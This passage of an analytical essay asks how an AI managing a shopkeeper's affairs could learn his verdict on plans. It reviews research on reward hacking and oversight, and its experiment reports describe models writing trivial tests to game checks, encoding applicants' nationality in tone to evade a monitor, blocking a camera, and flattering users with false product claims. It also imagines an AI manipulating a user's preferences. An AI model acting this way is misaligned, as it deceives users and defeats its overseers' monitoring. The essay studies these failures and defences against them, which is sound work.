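Arthur never closes the shop when Hugh is well, so the program would have to divide zero by zero to find the average rating in such weeks. Conditioning and intervention give the same answer only for combinations that sometimes occur. The hockey player never shoots when he is unfit, so nobody can find his scoring rate in that condition from his record. An intervention still gives an answer, zero, because an unfit player can't score under the rules of the example. The 0.1 for a healthy Hugh also came from the example. No method can produce that number from Arthur's records alone, so someone would have to ask Hugh or study other shopkeepers.

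Better records make this problem worse. If Arthur follows a fixed rule and the program's records include everything the rule depends on, those records determine what he will do, and every other action has a probability of zero. The condition that makes the two methods agree also leaves one of them without an answer for any action Arthur doesn't take, and a planner needs to compare those actions.

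A version of this is known as the five-and-ten problem in research on how agents should reason about their own choices. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and decides by looking for proofs about what it would get in each case. Suppose it finds a proof of the statement "If I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." It takes the five. The part about the ten is then true, because elementary logic counts an "if" sentence with a false first half as true. The agent has made no error of logic, yet it has taken the smaller note. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, shows that this can happen with some designs. If the agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true, then such a proof exists. Whether the agent finds it before a more sensible one depends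 on the order in which it searches.

Stalnaker rejected this reading of "if" for everyday speech, since believing that something won't happen is no reason to accept every claim about what would follow from it. His own account works for a person choosing between two banknotes, because in the nearest world where she takes the ten, she has ten dollars. But an agent that knows its program exactly can prove that the program outputs "five", so no possible world contains that same program taking the ten. For impossible suppositions, Stalnaker's function returns an "absurd world" in which every statement is true, so any claim about what would follow from taking the ten is again true. The agent can avoid this by supposing something possible, such as a slightly different program or a fault in the machinery. Armstrong's closest-model method may be more useful here than it was for Hugh. Arthur is an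 expert that knows too much about itself, and it could reason like an outsider who isn't sure what Arthur will decide.

The usual practical remedy is to give every action a nonzero probability. Schulte and Poupart mention a common training rule under which the agent acts at random with a small probability and otherwise follows its current plan. Suppose a random draw makes Arthur close Hugh's shop in 1% of weeks, whatever Hugh's health. Hugh is well in four weeks out of five, so Arthur closes the shop while Hugh is healthy about once in 125 weeks, and the low ratings for those closures will eventually appear in the records.

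The records must also show which closures were random. Without that information or a record of Hugh's health, we can only average the ratings over all closed weeks, which still gives about 0.87 because illness caused most of the closures. The average over the random closures alone is 0.26, which matches the prediction for the intervention. Randomised medical trials work the same way.

The information may be worth a week's lost trade, but it is harder to justify selling a business to get it. If copies of Arthur manage 900 thriving shops and sell 1% of them at random, nine owners lose a healthy business so that the rest can have better forecasts. Long plans are even harder to learn about this way, because their unusual steps rarely occur together. If each unusual step has a 1% chance, a plan with two of them comes up once in 10,000 attempts, and a plan with five once in ten billion. Random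 action can therefore teach Arthur about small, reversible steps that it takes often, but Arthur will have to rely on a model for the large, rare decisions that made designers want counterfactual answers.

### What Hugh would learn about Arthur

Suppose Hugh, in good health, arrives on Monday and finds that Arthur has closed the shop. He has lost a week's trade and learned something about Arthur, which may be malfunctioning or may have found a gas leak. Suppose he would rate an unplanned week off 0.4 on its own merits. He might rate the closure 0.1 if he decides Arthur is broken, or 0.7 if he trusts that Arthur had a good reason. A question about the closure has to specify whether his rating should take these inferences into account.

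*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* gives a small example of the same point, because the judge's order to act as if the brawl hadn't happened is evidence that it did. Random closures don't entirely avoid the difficulty. If Hugh knows that a lottery closed the shop, he learns nothing about Arthur's judgement, and his rating reflects what he thinks of losing a week to a lottery. He may feel quite differently about a closure that Arthur chose.

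If the designers want Hugh's opinion of closures as such, they can tell him why Arthur closed the shop and ask him to assume that it is working properly. But a forecast of how a plan would turn out has to include what Hugh would infer from the closure, since that affects what happens next. If Hugh thinks that Arthur sold a thriving business by mistake, he will probably take back control of his affairs before Arthur can move him to the coast. Yet the question "What would you say if the AI did A now and B later?" assumes that the move goes ahead, so Arthur has to add some explanation of why Hugh didn't prevent it. Perhaps Hugh never noticed anything odd, or Arthur persuaded him that nothing was wrong, or he tried to switch Arthur off and failed. His later verdict would be different in each case, and the question leaves open which one to assume.

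## The case that the person has no settled answer

The designers could fill in everything missing from the question by telling Arthur how the shop is doing, who buys it, and why Hugh lets the move go ahead. A sceptic can still doubt that Arthur has anything to predict, because Hugh may have no opinion about such a life until someone asks him or he lives it.

### Whether an answer exists before anyone asks

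The online post *A short dialogue on comparability of values* makes fun of the argument that we must have preferences because anyone can ask us to choose between two things. One speaker claims that a person can always compare a candlelit dinner with a sunset walk, since you can ask them to pick one, and if they can't, they probably value the two about equally. The other asks whether one mile is heavier than one hour. Nobody can pick there either, but we don't conclude that a mile and an hour weigh the same. When the first speaker objects that values also show in what people do, such as which of two buttons they press, the second labels the buttons "one mile is heavier than one hour" and "vice versa".

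The joke's point is that you can ask people anything, so being able to ask a question doesn't show that the question means anything. If Arthur asks Hugh to rate life on the coast, Hugh will give a number. His 0.4 may be an opinion he already held, or he may have made it up on the spot to be helpful.

One commenter replied that preferences lie in what people consistently do, whatever they say. The post's author answered that preferences inferred from behaviour would be messy and selfish, and that people wouldn't endorse them if they saw them described. For a shop that nobody has sold, there is also no behaviour to infer preferences from.

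The comparison with miles and hours isn't quite fair, though. Hugh can live on the coast and find out whether he enjoys it, but nothing that happens could make a mile heavier than an hour. Some signs would also distinguish an opinion from a guess. If Hugh lowers his rating on hearing that the house has no garden, and raises it on hearing that his sister lives nearby, the number reflects things he cares about, even if he had never put a number on them before.

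The philosopher Hájek raises a similar doubt with a different argument in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. He argues that if a coin is never tossed, it is false to say "If the coin were tossed, it would land heads", because nothing settles how a chancy process would have turned out. He borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, two people toss a coin, someone steals it before they see the result, and they disagree about how it landed. One of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they disagree about how it would have landed. Hájek thinks they are both wrong.

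Hájek concludes that a high chance of something happening is never enough to make it true that it would happen. If a coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads and you therefore say that it would land heads if tossed, you should say the same about each toss in a series of 100 million. You should then also say that all of them would land heads, but the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

His argument also works without chance. He imagines a thin glass with one tough spot on its base, and supposes that physics fixes the result of every blow. He still thinks "If the glass were struck, it would break" is false, because the sentence leaves open where the blow lands, and it could land on the tough spot. By this standard, "If Arthur sold the shop and moved Hugh, Hugh would rate the result 0.9" is unlikely to be true. The rating might depend on whether Hugh likes his neighbour or slept well the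 night before, and no description of the plan will cover every such detail.

### Whether a probability is enough

Hájek doesn't want people to stop talking this way. He thinks most false "would" sentences are close to a true one about what would very probably happen, and that using the first in place of the second is a small approximation. Arthur doesn't need even that approximation, because it can average over the ratings Hugh might give, as it did when it didn't know whether a buyer would keep Hugh's name above the door.

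Dorothy Edgington defended a view of conditionals that supports this reply in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. She argued that "if A had happened, B would have happened" expresses a judgement about B on the supposition that A happened, and does not state a fact. Such judgements are often uncertain. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, criticises her account and finds it surprising that conditionals, unlike other sentences, should need a theory that begins with probability. An engineer does not need to settle this dispute, as long as Arthur has some way to arrive at the probabilities.

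Hájek's manuscript gives two reasons to doubt this too. The chance of heads depends on who tosses the coin and how, so "if the coin were tossed" may not fix a single chance. Hájek also suspects that free acts have no chances, since people can make the frequency of their own free acts whatever they like, and Hugh's rating is presumably a free act. But Arthur doesn't need a physical chance here, only some degree of confidence about what Hugh will say, which Hugh's friends have as well.

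Vague descriptions cause more trouble, and how much depends on how the alternative would be rated. Keeping the shop and staying would get a later rating of 0.6. Suppose Arthur's forecast for selling and moving ranges from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on details the description leaves open. Arthur can sell without settling those details, because the whole range is above 0.6. If the forecast ranges from 0.3 to 0.95, Arthur needs a further rule. It will sell if it uses the midpoint, 0.625, and keep the shop if it assumes the worst. Hugh's answers don't determine which rule it should use.

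An AI that managed shops purely for profit would have this difficulty too, and Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a related one for moral theories that rank actions by their consequences. The difficulty is therefore a weak reason to give up on overseers in particular.

The mile and the hour are a harder test. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 press the button for "one mile is heavier". Arthur could then predict the next person's answer with 70% confidence and, if its designers had told it to maximise agreement, act on that prediction. A coherent probability over answers therefore gives Arthur something to predict, but it doesn't show that the answer should affect what Arthur does. To show that, the designers need evidence that Hugh's ratings track something he cares about, such as how the ratings respond to the garden and the sister.

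### Answers that change with the wording

Even if Hugh has views about the coast, he may give different answers on different days. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, which sets out an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, starts from the observation that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, but can recall their opinions on either as soon as a friend asks. Similarly, translators know a great deal that they can't recall by introspection and that comes to mind only when they see a sentence to translate.

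Armstrong turns this into a map from short prompts to the judgements they would set off in a person at a given time. A prompt might be a question from a friend, an email, or something on a television in the background. Each judgement consists of a small mental model of some situation and a verdict that one state of affairs in that model is better than another by some amount. The map records what the person would think, so they don't have to say anything.

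Armstrong wants something close to the person's uninfluenced first reaction, so each prompt has to be short and has to be the first that the person meets in the period, which might be a week. Both conditions limit how much the AI can change the person while finding out what they value. In an hour-long conversation, the AI could talk Hugh into loving the sea, and a first question might shape his answer to a second.

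A "one-step hypothetical" is a prompt about something the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. It goes a little beyond the person's everyday opinions, but nobody has to guess what they would think if they were much wiser. A question about life without the shop may well be a one-step hypothetical for Hugh.

Nobody could try all these prompts on a real person, so the AI would have to estimate how the person would answer them. Armstrong also expects the answers to conflict. Different wordings can call up different mental models of the same issue, or different verdicts within the same model, and new questions should produce more conflict than familiar ones. But he denies that the answers would be random. The way they vary with the wording is information about the person, and he hopes to assemble the person's values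 from the whole pattern.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, illustrates this with someone pricing a small violin. The prices vary widely and average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the description includes the (accurate) word "handmade". An AI could take the average, or give extra weight to the evening answers, of which there are fewer. It could also try to work out whether the person really cares about handmade things or just has a passing warm feeling on hearing the word. Armstrong thinks the choice should depend on the person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about which of their preferences should count.

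Hugh's 0.4 could be the average of similarly varied ratings. Suppose he rates the plan 0.7 when Arthur calls it "retiring to the coast" and 0.1 when Arthur calls it "giving up the shop". He rates keeping the shop and staying at 0.6, so the wording decides which plan he rates higher. Whether he would rather see the move as retirement or as loss is a question about his meta-preferences, and his answer may depend on wording too.

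Armstrong admits that a real AI could ask about the violin only once or twice before the questions changed the person's attitude. The AI might do better by watching them value many other things. If it had learned that they always pay more in the evening, or for anything "handmade", it could correct a single price for the time of day and the description. This is sensible for violins, which resemble other things people buy, but it helps less with Hugh, who has probably never made another decision like selling the shop.

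One of several objections in the comments on the two posts concerned a person who prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. The reply was that such preferences depend on circumstances, so the two needn't conflict. The objector agreed that this was an improvement but doubted that it went far enough, because nothing in the human mind seems to be a preference. On this view, "preference" is our name for a pattern in how people act, and a theory that treats preferences as parts of the mind may miss something important.

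A commenter, Avturchin, asked whether the prompts would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they would later stick to for consistency. For example, someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then find reasons for the answer. The reply was that both would happen to some extent, but that the later rationalising didn't matter because no one would actually ask most of the questions. Even so, the random answer would still go into the map.

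Responding to the violin example, the commenter tailcalled wondered whether Armstrong had it backwards and the first answers are the contaminated ones, since we usually expect people's opinions to become more valid as they think longer. This objection seems to me the most serious for designers who want verdicts on long plans. A snap judgement about a complicated plan is worth little, yet Armstrong has to keep the prompt short so that it doesn't change Hugh. A five-step plan doesn't fit into a short prompt, so the AI would have to assemble Hugh's values from smaller judgements and work out what they imply about the plan.

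### A verdict from someone else

The earlier problems came from asking Hugh, but the sale itself can also change what he values. Shope (1978) described a mistake he called the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a claim with a conditional, "if a happened, b would happen", and overlooking that a could itself help to make the claim true or false. Suppose we define "Hugh hasn't thought about the coast today" as "if we asked Hugh, he would truthfully say that he hadn't thought about the coast today". The question would make him think about it, so the definition gives the wrong result on every day when he hasn't thought about the coast.

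The same thing can happen with the sale. Suppose we define "life on the coast suits Hugh" as "if Arthur moved Hugh there, Hugh would say that it suited him". If a year there would make Hugh like the coast, then by this definition it already suits him today, even though he might hate it now. The designers commit the fallacy if they take his later contentment as proof that the move was right for him all along, but not if they only want to know how content he will be in a year.

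One old idea in moral philosophy for getting round the problem is to consult a better-informed version of the person. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that "full information" accounts define what is good for someone as roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the various ways her life might go. The informed version considers what would be good for the actual person, who knows less. A Hugh who knew everything would not need a guidebook to the coast, but he might well want the real Hugh to have one. Christiano's Hugh, with his assistants and powerful computers, is a less idealized version of this adviser.

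Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* against the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all their possible lives at once. You may need the tastes and temperament of someone who lives a life to know what it is like from the inside, and no one can simultaneously have the tastes of a devoted shopkeeper and those of a man glad to be rid of his shop. Norlin adds that, for Rosati, a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser changed by so much experience might care about different things.

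The philosopher David Sobel had raised related objections a year earlier. An adviser who tries one life after another will judge each in light of the earlier ones, so the order may affect his advice. Making him forget each life before the next begins would solve that, but he would still have to recover all the memories at the end and somehow weigh them together. A person's outlook also changes over the years, so there may be a different ideal adviser for each stage of life, and these advisers may disagree. Christiano's limit of a few hours avoids the worst of these problems, but it leaves the adviser knowing much less about life on the coast.

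L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience makes the difficulty more personal. She studies experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her standard example is having a first child. Prospective parents can't imagine the experience well enough to judge it beforehand, and the parents they might consult have already been changed by it. Retirement to the coast is surely milder than that, and Arthur could learn a good deal from other shopkeepers who made the move. Their reports would help it predict Hugh's 0.9, but wouldn't help it decide whether to care about the 0.9 more than the 0.4.

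The strongest reply to the sceptic is that Hugh still has an answer. His 0.4 and his 0.9 may both be definite, sincere and predictable, in which case he has two answers and the designers have no reason to prefer either.

### Standards for a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for such a reason. They begin with the usual model of an AI's decisions, in which the AI moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward at each step. They then add the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates what happens, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's action can change θ along with the rest of the world:

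T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person's mind is in state θ, leads to state s′ and state of mind θ′. A case is "normatively ambiguous" when no single way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Hugh ranks keeping the shop first today, but he may rank the move first after a year on the coast.

In the main example, Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at 100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

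Most readers will feel that the converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues point out that this feeling comes from the story. A different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, such as one in which the AI coaxes a man who is afraid of water into swimming lessons. We likewise can't tell from Hugh's 0.9 how he came to like the coast.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI could follow. To apply them to Hugh, suppose each rating is the value of one year. Suppose also that if he moves to the coast, he judges his first year there by today's tastes (0.4) and every later year by his new ones (0.9). If he stays and keeps the shop, his tastes don't change and each year is worth 0.6.

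| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Hugh | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Sell and move, if Arthur plans for two years or more | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Sell and move | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keep the shop | Locks in early views |
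| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Keep the shop | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their mind develops | Keep the shop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Keep the shop | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward influence |
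| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers select | Depends on the selection | Someone has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Keep the shop | Often permits only inaction |

The calculation for real-time reward works as it did for Bob. Selling gives a total reward of 0.4 after one year, compared with 0.6 for the alternative, but after two years it leads by 1.3 to 1.2. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change between them can't be reversed. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher by some margin than the best the unchanged person could get, an AI that follows this standard and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change. Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence raises reward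 immediately. In their example, clickbait raises a user's immediate reward but later reduces the user's trust in the system, so only an AI with a longer horizon would avoid it.

Initial reward, which relies on the person's present verdict, can also push people into lives they will hate, even though it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that follows his initial wishes will coax him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates every step at −10. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing them and pull him back if he recovers.

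Current training methods tend to use one of these standards without anyone choosing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks comes close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is similar to optimizing final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

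ParetoUD, one of two standards that Carroll and colleagues propose, lets an AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the options that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing option would be rated higher in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. In Hugh's case, the sale fails because he currently rates it 0.4 and staying 0.6. It would pass if he raised his rating to 0.65 on learning that he wouldn't miss his customers, provided that no other version of him he could become rated it below staying. The standard therefore allows for changes of mind that every version of Hugh would welcome, but it rules out a move that would make him happy for twenty years if even one version would rate it below staying.

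Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between caution that may amount to doing nothing and contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which wishes should count. That is a fair reply to the claim that the problem makes assistance impossible, but it is less reassuring about an AI that plans years ahead for someone, since a friend usually has less power than such an AI to shape who that person becomes.

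Carroll and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analysis. Their examples are very simple, and they assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this assumption makes the result stronger, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. Several of the standards also need a clear account of what it means for the AI to do nothing. That is hard to give for Arthur, because it already runs Hugh's affairs and its inaction might close the shop.

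Their model also cannot directly represent how a person feels about changing. Hugh might dislike the coast today but wish to become someone who could be happy there, or he might expect to be happy there but dread becoming that person. In either case, he could give the same 0.4 today and 0.9 next year.

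## The case for asking a different question

If Hugh's 0.4 and 0.9 are both sincere, asking him more carefully won't tell Arthur which one to follow. Some researchers would rather ask Hugh an easier question than have him judge a whole life he hasn't lived. He could rate only Arthur's next step, or rate a plan after seeing a simulation of where it leads. He could also judge a single day and choose who should judge the next one.

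### Rating only the next step

Christiano calls an agent "act-based" if it does what its overseer wants it to do now, rather than working out the overseer's long-term goals and pursuing those. Such an agent wouldn't lie to Hugh, simply because Hugh doesn't want it to. Christiano's approval-directed agent is act-based. The question for Hugh becomes whether Arthur should put the shop on the market this week.

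An agent that ignored next year would be a poor manager, so somebody has to look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give that job to the overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the total of all the rewards that follow it:

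r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA trains the action only on

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for later ones.

Suppose Arthur could flatter Hugh in March to get high ratings in April. Ordinary training would reinforce the flattery, because the reward for Arthur's actions in March includes April's ratings. Under MONA, the reward for the flattery depends only on how Hugh rates it in March. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the rating of the current step, for example by making a bad sale sound good.

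MONA is designed to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward for behavior that its designers wouldn't want and that requires at least two steps. It doesn't address reward hacking that can be done in a single step.

### MONA against ordinary training

The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments, giving both the same rewards. In one, a language model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote about ten test cases, which another model rated for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Then it wrote a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. The easy way to cheat is to write tests that are correct but trivial. For example, if the program is supposed to count certain items in a list, the model can test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns zero.

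Models with ordinary training learned to cheat like this. They earned high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests not used in training. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

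Trivial tests are still correct tests, so it isn't obvious why the MONA models didn't write them too. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, about this. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the rating model gave slightly higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, but he expected a model trained that way to keep its initial habit of writing reasonable tests, because training wouldn't reward a change. So MONA removed the reward for cheating, but the good tests seem to have come from the model's initial habits and the rater's slight preference for thorough tests.

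The second environment involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in all of them, which made nationality very useful to a model that could hide it in the rewrite.

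The models with ordinary training conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of their summaries. In one example, a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asks to borrow $5,000. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described her finances as sound. When she was English, with every other detail the same, it warned that she had very little money left over. The monitor detected almost none of this, giving an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To check that nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality. The scores of the ordinary models dropped sharply, while those of the MONA models stayed the same. The MONA models scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

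The last environment was a grid on which a simple agent had to push one box into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for every other step. A camera ended the round when it detected a box dropping in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the short-sighted agent performed less reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a moderate horizon at which the agent did the job well without blocking the camera.

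MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. They gave no general estimate of this loss. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, for which they thought monitoring was enough. They developed it for agents whose tricks people can no longer detect.

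They also warn against training an agent on a monitor's verdicts. If a scanner looks for malicious code in outgoing messages, an agent with ordinary training may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to do this, since compressing the code wouldn't look more useful to the overseer.

### Who looks ahead

An overseer who rates future usefulness has to answer the counterfactual question, at least roughly, as Hugh must when he rates single steps for an approval-directed agent. Under MONA, the overseer also decides whether to judge the move to the coast by his present tastes or by the ones he expects to have there.

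The experiments are good evidence that short-sighted training removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, but little evidence about whether a person can judge the first step of a plan that will change them. In the two environments with language models, the first-step scores covered the correctness of test cases and mentions of nationality, and no person gave any of the ratings. Nobody had to predict their own later opinion.

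Hugh might want to base his rating on evidence about what the sale would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loans. Instead of asking a rater for an opinion of the summary, they gave it to a second model, which was no longer learning, and used the score of that model's loan decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the second model responded to the hints. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer, and never on its actual outcome. The overseer can consult a prediction market or commission a research project first, as long as nobody uses the real outcome.

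MONA therefore relies on present verdicts. If living on the coast is the only way Hugh could discover that he likes it, that discovery could never raise the approval for sending him there.

Overseers can also be misled by the outcomes they imagine. Filan raised an objection to short-sighted training that the researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. They may picture a book that sells well and approve of the paragraph, without realising that the book is propaganda in favour of AI. The AI then earns approval for the opening of a harmful long-term plan, although it was trained to look only one step ahead. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the first steps of such plans usually look odd to people, and that even a slightly lower rating is enough to discourage the AI from taking them. That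 seems right for blocking a camera, but less so for a well-written paragraph, which may not look odd at all.

### An imagined overseer

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, defended approval-directed agents on different grounds in 2026. He starts from a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high score from a scoring program has a reason to rewrite the program. Its designers can prevent this by having the agent score every plan, including a plan to rewrite the program, with the current version. An agent that wants a high rating from a person has a similar reason to deceive or manipulate them, and the matching solution is to rate each plan by the person's current judgment, so a plan to brainwash Hugh would get a low rating because he hasn't been brainwashed yet.

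Byrnes sees two problems. No real person could judge that many plans, since someone on an ordinary day considers several every second, so the AI would need a learned substitute for Hugh, which might come to differ from him. The substitute would also know only what Hugh knows, so it couldn't help with a plan to build a new technology that Hugh couldn't understand. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods solve either problem.

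Byrnes does think people show that such an arrangement is possible. People who take pride in being honest usually admire someone who values honesty. They would love that person's praise, but they won't use a trick to get it, because they can imagine how appalled that person would be. This imagined reaction settles their choice before the person they admire has any real reaction. Byrnes offers this as an illustration and says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

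A commenter objected that nothing corrects an imagined overseer whose approval has drifted away from what is actually good. The commenter also suspected that people have the same trouble with overseers who know too little, which might be why some of the most able choose mathematics, where others can check their results, over philosophy or long-term strategy. The commenter thought people in those harder fields mostly want the approval of real colleagues. Byrnes replied that a few people who sometimes act from this kind of pride, even when sure nobody will find out, are enough to show that a brain can work this way.

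The first objection also applies to MONA, whose ban on using real outcomes rules out the most obvious way to correct an overseer's mistakes.

### Showing the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, want chatbot ratings to reflect outcomes. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give straight after a conversation. If the conversation is about what to buy, the rating is partly a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that forecast more favorable by exaggerating. In RLHS, short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a model simulates what the user would decide and what would happen as a result, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing this. The outcomes are simulated because waiting for real ones would be slow and would mean letting people come to harm to collect the data.

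Both kinds of rating estimate how well things will go for the user. The immediate rating relies on what the user believes after talking to the chatbot, while the hindsight rating relies on a separate model of the world, and the developers can withhold the conversation from that model.

The experiments covered shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In each case the chatbot could see the details of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A large language model played the user, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings, and the researchers used 10,000 of its comparisons to train each smaller chatbot. They also scored the user's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1.

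Liang and colleagues report these averages for one of the shopping chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the evaluator saw before rating | Satisfaction | Actual benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The conversation and part of the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The conversation and the full outcome | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The simulated users of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, which scored 0. In one conversation, a chatbot of this kind said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight truthfully said that none of the televisions had it. A second training algorithm produced much the same pattern.

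The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
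| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The share of scenarios with false claims fell from 80% to zero, although there were only ten scenarios and the chatbots' answers had been prepared in advance. The benefit also seems to extend beyond shopping. On a general test of whether models avoid making things up, a chatbot with hindsight training averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before any of this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

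### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate. The chatbot's words don't affect the simulator's errors, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. Their theoretical result also holds if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world.

But the errors remain, and the chatbot still influences what the user chooses. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that every house on the coast is quiet. Arthur can't cause this error, but it would get better ratings by steering Hugh towards the coast, so training would reinforce the steering.

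A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that, when an evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, what happens afterwards can change the comparison between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each step is a year, rewards run from 0 to 1, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Ten simulated years then leave up to 3.1 undecided, out of a possible total of 10. A television reveals whether it has 8K resolution on the first day, but a move to the coast may take years to judge.

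The method also fits Hugh's case badly because Liang and colleagues treat the user's preferences as fixed. That is reasonable for televisions, since a customer who needs 8K resolution on Monday will still need it when the set arrives, so hindsight only adds facts. Suppose Arthur shows today's Hugh a simulation of his life on the coast. Hugh may learn that he wouldn't miss his customers as he fears, but if he sees a man with different tastes enjoying himself, he still has to decide whether that enjoyment counts in favor of that life. Asking the simulated man instead would again give the verdict of a later Hugh.

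Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight more generally. They see RLHS as a remedy for single-step flattery, which MONA can't prevent. But they offer their own loan experiment with the second model as an example of how judging by outcomes brings back longer schemes. They would rather keep using foresight and address flattery in other ways.

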